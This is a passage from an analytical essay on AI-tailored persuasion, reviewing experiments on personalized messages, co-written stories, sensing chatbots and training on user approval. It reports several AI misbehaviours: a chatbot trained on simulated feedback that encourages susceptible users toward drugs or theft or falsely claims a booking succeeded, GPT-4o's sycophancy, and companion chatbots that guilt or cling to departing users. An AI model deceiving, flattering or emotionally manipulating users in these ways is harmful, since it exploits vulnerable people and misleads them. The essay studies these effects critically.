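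A fact about someone can be correct without mattering to them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to demographics or opinions shouldn't help if the recipient gives them little weight. Ines, for example, may rarely think of herself in terms of her age group, but she has thought a great deal about her father's debts.

How a system uses the data may matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models fine-tuned on preference data over models that only had facts about the user in the prompt. But people can like a model's answers without changing their minds because of them.

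Limited data probably doesn't fully explain why personalization adds so little. In the British experiments, people had explained in their own words why they held their opinions, which is much more relevant than their age or sex, yet personalization still added less than one point. A strong generic message also leaves less room for improvement.

Suppose 70 percent of the insurer's customers respond best to a letter about protecting their children, and 30 percent to a letter about debt. The right letter moves a customer 8 points towards buying a policy, and the wrong one 4 points. Sending everyone the letter about children gives an average of

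0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8.

Perfect tailoring would give 8, a gain of only 1.2 points. If the system picks the right letter with probability q, the average is 8q + 4(1 − q), which exceeds 6.8 only when q is above 0.7. A system that is right 65 percent of the time would lower the average to 6.6, even though it does better than a coin toss. In general, tailoring every message pays only if

q > (G − W) / (C − W).

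In the donation study, how often a profile must be right for tailoring to match a generic post depends heavily on the outcome measured. In the second experiment, people could like a post (scored 1), dislike it (−1) or stay neutral (0). GPT-4.5's generic posts averaged 0.65, its correctly tailored posts 0.68 and its wrongly tailored posts 0.46, so a profile would have to be right about 86 percent of the time. For donations to model and human posts together, the threshold is only about 4 percent, because wrongly tailored posts raised almost as much as generic ones.

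Both thresholds are rough, since the difference between 0.68 and 0.65 wasn't significant and a real profile would seldom be wrong about all four facts at once. But they show why a company that measures only likes could reach the opposite conclusion about tailoring from one that measures only sales.

A sender can avoid most of the penalty by tailoring a message only when it is confident. In these experiments, the models in the tailored conditions had to tailor every message, even when they had no good reason in the profile to do so. An insurer would probably do better to send most customers the letter about children and keep the letter about debt for the few whose messages mention a parent who died owing money.

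## Stories written around the reader's own life

Ines can argue with the claim in a letter about inherited debt. She might tell herself that her own finances are in order, or that insurers would say this to anybody. A story about a woman in her dead father's kitchen gives her less to argue with, because it contains no advice to buy anything. Language models can now make Ines herself the main character of such a story.

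### Absorption and doubt

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that stories can change beliefs through narrative transportation, a state in which a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events of the story. They suggested that absorbed readers may be less able or willing to object, and that the events may come to resemble something the reader has lived through. Readers may also grow attached to the characters, whose experiences then have more influence on their beliefs.

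The researchers measured transportation with 15 statements that readers rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. The statements cover whether the story affected the reader emotionally, whether the reader's mind wandered, and how vividly the reader pictured each character. A true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall scored 74. The researchers' rewrite, in which a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle, scored 62.

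Readers who were more absorbed in the murder story generally held beliefs closer to the ones it implied, for example that such violence is common. They also doubted the story less. In one experiment, 69 students went back through the text and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. But absorption might not have reduced scepticism, because sceptical readers might simply have been less able to become absorbed. The sample was also too small to test whether the change in beliefs came from having fewer doubts.

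To test whether being absorbed in a story changes readers' beliefs, Green and Brock had 165 students read about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to harm each other. Some read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Those looking for words were less absorbed (59 against 64), and their beliefs about loyalty and friendship were less in line with the story (4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale). Students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50. The difference in beliefs between the two reading groups was small, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how well students remembered the story. Calling the story fact or fiction made no difference.

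The original theory held that absorbed readers temporarily lose touch with their own lives. *Narrative Transportation*, a later review by Green and Appel (2024), describes evidence that they also think more about themselves. A story can call up memories that support its message, but readers whose experience contradicts it may become critical. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a 2004 study of 152 students, those who found a story more realistic tended to be more absorbed in it. A story set in the reader's own kitchen could therefore be unusually absorbing, but it could also fail because the reader would notice details the writer got wrong.

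### The As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about their own lives as if a policy problem had affected them. It uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

A participant first answers questions about daily life. In the experiment on science funding, these covered a health concern, a typical Friday afternoon and ways of coping with stress. The Initializer then writes an opening. For someone with a heart condition, it might describe phoning for an appointment and learning that the next one with a cardiologist is 14 months away, because the hospital has lost a government grant for training specialists. The Predictor forecasts how the delay would affect this person, and the Storyteller combines the opening and the forecast into a short plot.

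The participant sees only the opening and continues from there. Whenever the participant pauses, the Autocompleter uses the hidden plot to suggest a few more words. The participant can press Tab to accept them or ignore them and keep typing.

The researchers tested the system on 1,007 Americans with the science funding scenario and on 894 with a scenario in which a cyberattack disables satellites, disrupting phones, navigation and card payments. In each experiment, they randomly assigned about a third of participants to write with the system for six or seven minutes. Another third read an expert-written story. The science funding story was about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new therapy, and the satellite story was a NATO workshop's account of a day without satellites. The rest used the same system to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into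 colours.

Afterwards everyone answered questions about their policy attitudes and about closeness, meaning how relevant the issue felt to their own lives and how easily they could imagine its effects. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the As-If group scored.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
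| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means that a random person from the As-If group would support satellite security more than a random reader of the expert's story about 65 percent of the time. A difference of 0.16 corresponds to about 55 percent, and no difference to 50 percent.

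The closeness results are very similar across the two subjects, but they were also easier to get than the other results. One question asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding could affect them personally. The As-If group had just spent six minutes describing exactly that, while the comparison group had read about a girl's successful treatment.

The experiments also cannot show how much the personal details contributed, because Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system as a whole, without separating personalization from the opening scene or the act of writing. Earlier experiments on tailored messages isolated the effect of the match by using wrong profiles. An equivalent test here would have people continue an opening based on a stranger's job and Friday afternoon.

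### Why attitudes moved more on satellites

The researchers think the attitude results differed because people had already made up their minds about science funding. In two years of American national news, they found 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology explained 3.9 percent of the variation in the comparison groups' attitudes to science funding, but only 0.7 percent for satellites.

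Differences between participants fit this explanation. Among those who rated their familiarity with science funding at 2 or less out of 7, the system raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. Among everyone else, the effect was zero. The satellite experiment showed the same tendency, with effects of 0.68 for less familiar participants and 0.47 for the rest. But in a direct test, less familiar people responded significantly more only when the comparison was with unrelated writing.

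The questions also differed between the experiments. The satellite experiment used seven sliders about importance, spending and voting, while the science funding experiment used two questions, one of which asked how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade. A story about a future cut gives readers little reason to revise their view of the past decade, so the change in questions could explain some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54.

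Satellite participants may also have changed their minds because they learned something. About a third of the substantive comments on what had worked described discovering how much daily life depends on satellites, and many of these were about having no cash when cards stop working. The expert's story also described everyday consequences, so information probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But people could learn more by working out what would go wrong in their own evening than by reading about someone else's.

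### Who supplied the feeling

In early tests, people objected when the system described their feelings for them. Someone would type "I was" and the Autocompleter would finish the sentence with an emotion the person didn't feel. The researchers therefore instructed it to describe what happened next and leave thoughts and feelings to the writer.

In the finished stories, the text participants wrote themselves contained more first-person pronouns and more words for nervousness and other negative emotions than the suggestions they accepted. Words such as "feel", "worried" and "panic" came disproportionately from participants, while "street", "kitchen" and "nearby" came disproportionately from the system. This difference is little evidence of what models can do, because the researchers had told the model to avoid feelings. The stories do show that a system can make a risk feel personal without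 predicting anyone's emotions.

A co-writing system doesn't have to recover the person-by-item signal, which was the hardest problem in the earlier research on prediction. Digital twins recovered little of it. If an insurer's website asked Ines to imagine her son sorting through her papers, and suggested a drawer, a lamp and an unopened envelope, she would add her father's debts herself. The insurer could frighten her even if it knew far less about her fears than she does.

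Participants accepted 4,068 of the system's 23,496 suggestions, or about 17 percent. Those who accepted more of the system's text felt no closer to the issue and supported the policies no more strongly than those who accepted less. Some suggestions were wrong about the participant's life, including one that described a participant phoning an aunt who had died.

Feeling close to an issue also differed from being moved by a story. Readers of the story about the girl with cancer rated its emotional effect on them at an average of 4.57 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had written about their own delayed treatment averaged 4.02, even though they felt closer to the issue. In the satellite experiment, the writers were more moved than the readers, averaging 4.13 against 3.65. When the researchers combined the experiments and controlled for closeness, the system had no further effect on transportation,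 which makes it more likely that attitudes changed through personal relevance. But they measured closeness, transportation and attitudes in the same session, so they can't tell which came first.

### Letters from a future child

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave readers a finished text instead of a writing partner. The participants were American parents with a child aged 15 or younger, and all of them could read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported a set of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them.

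One group read about the two futures in short factual reports. A second read about them in letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. The third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, chose a picture of the child as an adult, and received letters in that child's voice. The parents then rated their support for the policies from 1 to 7 and decided whether to keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity.

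| Average result | Report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Support for the policies (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Donated the bonus | 46% | 50% | 51% |

Both letters raised empathy, but neither had a detectable effect on policy support or donations. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's on either outcome.

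The sample letters suggest one reason, which is that the two versions are nearly identical. The child's version opens with "Dear dad", names the city, and mentions a wedding, held under new trees in the good future and moved indoors because of polluted air in the bad one. Otherwise, both versions describe the same smog, solar panels and tax debates. Parents rated the realism of the child's letter at 4.55 out of 7, only slightly above the midpoint. So the experiment tested whether it helps to put a child's name on a general letter. A letter that drew on what the child loves or what the parent regrets might have a larger effect, though nobody has shown this.

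### The parents who stopped reading

The results cover 1,654 of the 2,422 parents who passed the attention and quality checks. As they had said they would, Powdthavee and colleagues excluded the other 32 percent, who hadn't read both futures. This exclusion keeps only parents who received the whole treatment, but it may also undo the random assignment.

The final groups had 659 parents for the report, 515 for the stranger's letters and 480 for the child's. If each group started with about 807 people, about 82 percent finished the report, 64 percent the stranger's letters and 59 percent the child's. Parents who finish two long letters about the climate may differ from those who finish two lists of bullet points.

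Suppose that the letters have no effect at all. Of every 100 parents, 60 would finish either kind of text, and their support for the policies averages 6.0. Another 20 would finish only the report, and theirs averages 5.2. The average for people who finish the report is then

(60 × 6.0 + 20 × 5.2) ÷ 80 = 5.8,

while the average for people who finish the letters is 6.0. The letters seem to raise support by 0.2 points when all they did was drive away the less committed parents. If the letters had instead driven away the most worried parents, the same bias could hide a real gain.

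The first case seems more plausible, since people who care about the climate are presumably more willing to read about it. If so, the letters' effect on support might be even weaker than it looks, and part of the rise in empathy might not be real. The remaining groups were similar in politics, income and education, and adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but these traits don't measure how much a parent already cared. Comparing all 2,422 parents by the text they were assigned, whether or not they finished it, would avoid the problem.

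### Why the results differ

The two research teams moved people's feelings by similar amounts. The stranger's letter raised empathy by about 0.44 standard deviations and the child's letter by about 0.38, close to the As-If Machine's effect on closeness compared with an expert's story. The letters did move parents, so a lack of emotional effect doesn't explain why they failed.

Co-writing is the most obvious difference between the designs. A person who invents the consequences of a disaster may find them harder to dismiss than someone who reads about them in a letter from a computer. But people also co-wrote the stories about science funding, and their attitudes barely changed. So co-writing might help explain why the satellite stories did better than the letters, but it can't explain why they did better than the funding stories.

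Familiarity with the subject fits all three results better. Most American parents have heard about climate change for years, and their support was already at 5.8 out of 7. The confidence intervals for the letters allow a gain of at most about 0.11 standard deviations. This is close to the 0.10 to 0.16 for science funding and far below the figures for satellites, about which few people had an opinion to defend.

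The comparison groups also differed. The climate report covered the same two futures as the letters, so any advantage for the letters had to come mainly from how they presented those futures. The comparison group that wrote about a celebrity, however, learned nothing about satellites. Supporting climate action also required more of people, since the policies included higher income taxes and the donation cost real money, while people could rate satellite security as important just by moving a slider.

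The letters made the good future seem better and the bad one worse, but they may also have made the good future seem less likely. Parents who read a letter rated that future less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points out of 7 for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Details such as butterflies in a restored forest may be touching but sound too good to be true. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is more a lead for another experiment than a finding.

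### From feeling to attitude to action

A storyteller who wants someone to act is counting on a chain in which the story changes a feeling, the feeling changes an attitude, and the attitude changes what the person does. It is tempting to assume the second link from surveys, because people who feel more usually support more. If feeling caused all of that difference, then

predicted change in attitude = rise in feeling × difference in attitude per unit of feeling.

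The table applies this to three of the comparisons. The climate figures are in points on the seven-point scales, and the others are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Rise in feeling | Attitude per unit | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's letter against climate report | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Science funding against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
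| Satellites against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

For climate and science funding, changes in feeling did not lead to changes in attitude. A parent who has worried about future generations for years is likely to feel empathy with them and to support climate policy. A letter can produce some of that empathy in ten minutes, but the support may depend on the years of worry. For satellites, attitudes rose slightly more than the formula predicts, which is consistent with closeness changing minds but doesn't prove it.

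Stories that aren't personalized can also affect readers' respect and trust without changing their positions on an issue. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 2,480 comments about a school district's new boundaries into 124 first-person stories. In a controlled experiment, stories built on experiences produced more respect and trust than stories built on opinions, but they didn't change people's positions on diversity in education.

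There is much less evidence about whether these stories change what people do. The satellite participants rated their likelihood of voting against a candidate who cut funding at 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 62 for readers of the expert's story and 58 for people who had written about something else. They answered minutes after imagining the disaster, and nobody checked what they did later.

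Only the climate experiment measured behavior. The share of parents who donated was 3 to 4 percentage points higher with the letters, with confidence intervals running from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of 9 or 10. The study is therefore too small to rule out an increase that would matter to a charity. But the letters were meant to change parents' support for climate policy, and that support stayed the same. Any real rise in donations would therefore have had another cause, and some parents may have given 50 cents because a letter had made them sad.

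## Adjusting text to the reader's reactions

Almost a third of the parents in Powdthavee and colleagues' climate experiment didn't finish reading, and a company could have used that information to write shorter letters. In a feedback loop, a system repeatedly shows someone a text, records the reaction and changes the next text accordingly. The steering system that plans suspense from passage to passage also corrects itself, but it uses another model's predictions of readers' reactions instead of their actual reactions.

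### Keeping whatever works

Suppose the insurer has ten endings for the drawer story and sends each to 100,000 customers. Nine of the endings would sell a policy to 1.0 percent of readers. The tenth, in which the woman finds her own school reports under the bills, would sell one to 1.2 percent. Nobody at the company knows this in advance. The weaker endings bring in about 1,000 sales each, with a standard deviation of

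√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31,

so the tenth stands out clearly with about 1,200. The company keeps that ending, has a language model write ten variations on it and repeats the test. If the winner of each round sells 10 percent more than the last winner, sales almost double in seven rounds.

The company can sell more policies without understanding its readers or knowing why an ending works. Its managers might credit the reader's guilt about school fees when the ending works because it is shorter. But a feedback loop improves only the reaction it records. If the company counts sales, it will keep an ending that frightens people into buying policies they cancel a month later.

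Finding what works on Ines alone is harder because she gives so few reactions. Suppose she would reply to 30 percent of messages about her son and 50 percent of messages about her father. After 50 messages of each kind, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the 20-point gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. An insurer that writes to her once a month would need more than eight years to send those 100 messages, while a chatbot she talks to every evening could send them in a week.

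### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether it could change the emotions people expressed by changing what they read. For a week, the company altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). The software left out some posts with positive words for one group and some posts with negative words for another. For control groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random.

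People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points of all the words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Participants wrote fewer than 200 words each on average that week, so hiding positive posts made a difference of about one positive word for every five or six people. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Even with an effect of 0.02, a random person from the control group would use positive words more often than a random person who saw fewer positive posts only about 50.6 percent of the time.

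Kramer and colleagues argued that at Facebook's scale even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They are right about the total, but the effect on each person is still small. The researchers counted words rather than measuring feelings, and someone can match the tone of friends' posts without feeling any sadder. People whose feeds lost positive posts wrote about 3 percent fewer words, and a company that depends on activity may care more about that drop than about the change in tone.

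The software didn't adjust to how each person responded, so the experiment wasn't a feedback loop. A system that hid more posts from the people who reacted most might have had a larger effect.

The participants didn't know about the experiment and had no chance to opt out. According to the paper, the experiment was one of Facebook's continual tests of changes to its News Feed, and participants had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its rules on human research didn't cover the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma defended the journal's decision to publish and noted that federal consent rules didn't bind a private company. But he was concerned that Facebook's practices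 might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out.

### A chatbot with heart-rate and pupil data

Harari expected body sensors to provide the reactions that a record of page turns leaves out. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model also received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

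While the sensing was hidden, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the body data and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Even the higher rating is just below the midpoint of the scale. Over all four conversations, including those after the disclosure, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 percent) and 12 of 46 without it (26 percent).

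These differences are large, but 24 people is a very small sample, and each person discussed a different topic in each conversation. The estimated effect of sensing on opinion was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

The researchers changed the chatbot's instructions along with the data. With sensing on, the prompt contained the person's body data and instructions to infer their state, choose a tone and adapt the argument. With sensing off, it contained neither. In an earlier trial, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both the data and the instructions, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the data. So the body data affected what the model wrote, but this trial didn't measure persuasion. A better comparison would keep the instructions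 and give the chatbot another person's heart rate, much as researchers on tailored messages use a stranger's profile.

The chatbot may have seemed more persuasive with sensing because it made more assertions and asked fewer questions. In the conversation logs, on average, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92 percent without it. A developer could produce that style without any sensor.

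The experiment also did not show that the model judged anyone's emotions correctly. Wei and colleagues describe the signals as ambiguous, and the measurements included time when participants were speaking, which can itself change heart rate.

After the disclosure, the advantage in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on opinions didn't clearly change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the study can't separate its effect from the effects of tiredness or practice. One participant said that even after learning about the sensing, they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

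### Training a model on users' approval

A company can also use people's reactions to change the model itself. It trains a reward model to predict which replies will get a thumbs-up or a heart, then trains the chatbot to get high scores from it. Approval is a useful signal because people tend to like good answers, but they also like flattery, so this training can reward flattery too.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, adjusted Meta's chatbot using the heart reactions people gave its messages. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, or roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Its tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often used a heart to close a conversation, so a model with too much weight on hearts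 could start ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more of them.

Some users may also approve of replies that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate users and their feedback. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most approved of sound advice, but 2 percent approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. After training, the chatbot encouraged those 2 percent and responded appropriately to the others.

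It may seem that the other 98 percent should have outweighed them. Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90 percent of the time and of sound advice 40 percent of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10 percent of the time and of sound advice 80 percent of the time. The average approval for three policies is then

sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.792

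encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802.

Training favours the last policy as long as something in the conversation, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot, distinguishes the two groups. The model doesn't need a detailed picture of anyone. A company that tracked average approval would see it rise by one percentage point and might consider that an improvement.

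Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users from the original. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. Instead of learning to claim that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk people out of booking.

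The users in the experiment were simulated, and the susceptible ones were fairly easy to identify because Williams and colleagues had asked for their descriptions to include details implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The results were similar when the model wasn't told that the users were gullible, but real people may give weaker clues.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

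OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

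The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Like the insurer with its endings, OpenAI kept a variant because users approved of it, but the variant turned out to be one the company didn't want.

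OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed. The company also did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users, as models did in the simulations. *Position* (2026), which argues for models designed around users' well-being, describes a more general danger. When people reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat sympathy and agreement as the same thing. Someone who fears that his neighbours are spying on him may need to hear that the fear sounds exhausting, without being told that he is right.

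Newer research suggests that models also become sycophantic during stages of training that don't reward approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 80 to 82 percent during preference training, then to 94 percent during a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

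Part of the disagreement may be about measurement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. That count depends on both how strongly the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and later stages of training mostly change the firmness.

These findings suggest that removing preference training wouldn't remove sycophancy, but they don't show what happens when a company keeps training a model on clicks from its own users. Paid raters usually judge conversations they didn't take part in, so the model has no information about them. Users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate, which allowed Williams and colleagues' model to treat some users differently from others.

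### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many of these apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so the companies that run them have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations on each app, in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

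On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Some chatbots said they existed only for the user, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellness app, never used such appeals, so a companion app can do without them. The chatbots had very little information about the user after only four exchanges.

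The researchers measured the effects by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
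|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint worked by making people curious. They didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more than people who received the neutral farewell did. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one.

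When a chatbot appeals to someone not to leave, extra messages are a poor sign that the person wanted to stay, though a company that counted only messages would record them as engagement. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which someone had answered such an appeal. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. Others answered angrily.

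A feedback loop would probably keep the hint, because it held people longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested for both time spent and lost customers could therefore adopt it without anyone intending to manipulate users. The study doesn't show whether the apps' appeals arose this way. Designers might have chosen them deliberately, or the models might have imitated clingy characters in fiction. The longest average delay was only about a minute and a half, among paid participants who had just started using the chatbot.

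Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, looked at much longer relationships. They interviewed 16 young adults with current or former AI romantic partners, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her app, but her companion's farewell made her reconsider. Another woman's companion, which a user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book, threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship.

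Personal information mattered more in this study than in the experiments on goodbyes. One participant grew fonder of her companion as it learned about her and their conversations changed. Another felt cared for when her companion mentioned a small detail from days before. The study had 16 volunteers, so it can't show how common such experiences are. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how these experiences might build on one another, as a chatbot's constant presence leads people to rely on it emotionally and their reliance keeps it present.

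### Chat histories as records of reactions

A personality profile describes Ines in general terms, whereas a chat history contains her replies to thousands of messages. It might show that she writes three paragraphs when a chatbot asks about her father and changes the subject when it asks about money. An insurer that obtained the history could start from these reactions instead of spending eight years collecting its own. It could still misjudge what caused them, because nobody assigned the messages at random. For example, Ines may have written at length about her father because it was his birthday.

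Such records can be sold in a bankruptcy. Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the assets for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included profiles, IP addresses, and risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged. A buyer looking for susceptible people might find these scores useful, whatever their original purpose.

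Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale. According to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*, they said users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as doctors and therapists. They also said the proposed agreement did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data, including reselling it.

On December 2, Character.AI announced that the winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that other parts of the bid bring its value to $32 million, and that a judge must still approve the sale, with a hearing set for December 7. In Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, Character.AI says it isn't selling data to a data buyer. User information moves with the platform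 so that people can keep using their accounts, but the transfer excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the buyer plans to use the chats for emotional targeting. But the bid is less than two dollars for each adult American account, and the buyer would also get the app and a running business. By comparison, Park and colleagues had to interview each participant for two hours to build their simulations. Character.AI's privacy policy had said the company didn't sell personal information for money. The attorneys general warned that the proposed agreement wouldn't require the buyer to keep that promise or to honour users' requests to delete their chats.

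## When emotional influence becomes manipulation, and what limits it

A company with a lonely man's chat history could use it to write stories that comfort him, or to offer him a loan on the evenings when he feels worst. Both uses would influence him through his feelings, but so do novels, sermons and charity appeals, which few people would call manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes some emotional influence manipulative, and lawmakers have had to set limits without an agreed definition.

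### What philosophers mean by manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. People who discover such an influence feel played. Lying counts as manipulation on this view because giving people false beliefs is one way to steer them without their noticing.

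But a lot of manipulation happens in the open. Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) that a parent knows what a nagging teenager wants. Susser and his co-authors reply that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip someone are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That is plausible for some guilt trips but hard to believe about nagging, which works because the parent notices it.

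Another definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Read strictly, this excludes nearly everything, since most people who are guilt-tripped by a friend still think about what to do. The definition could be loosened to cover any influence that isn't a rational argument, but it would then include graphic pictures on cigarette packets and asking a child to imagine how his victim felt. Some philosophers would count fitting emotions as part of reason, but they then have to say which emotions are fitting, which is close to the original question of when emotional influence is manipulative.

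Noggle himself argues that manipulators cause mistakes. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. He described manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. In 2025 he extended this to pressure, where the mistake is acting against one's better judgment, as when a parent buys a child a phone to end the nagging while still thinking it a bad idea. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works this way.

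Supporters of this approach also disagree about whose standard applies. Some define manipulation as causing feelings that the speaker considers unwarranted, others as causing feelings that really are unwarranted. Under the first definition, a preacher who believes in hell and makes a congregation terrified of it is not manipulating them, because he thinks their terror is appropriate. Under the second, whether he is manipulating them depends on whether hell exists.

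### A thriller, a sponsored story and a lonely user

The definitions give different answers about three kinds of emotional writing.

| Case | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason? | Causes a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
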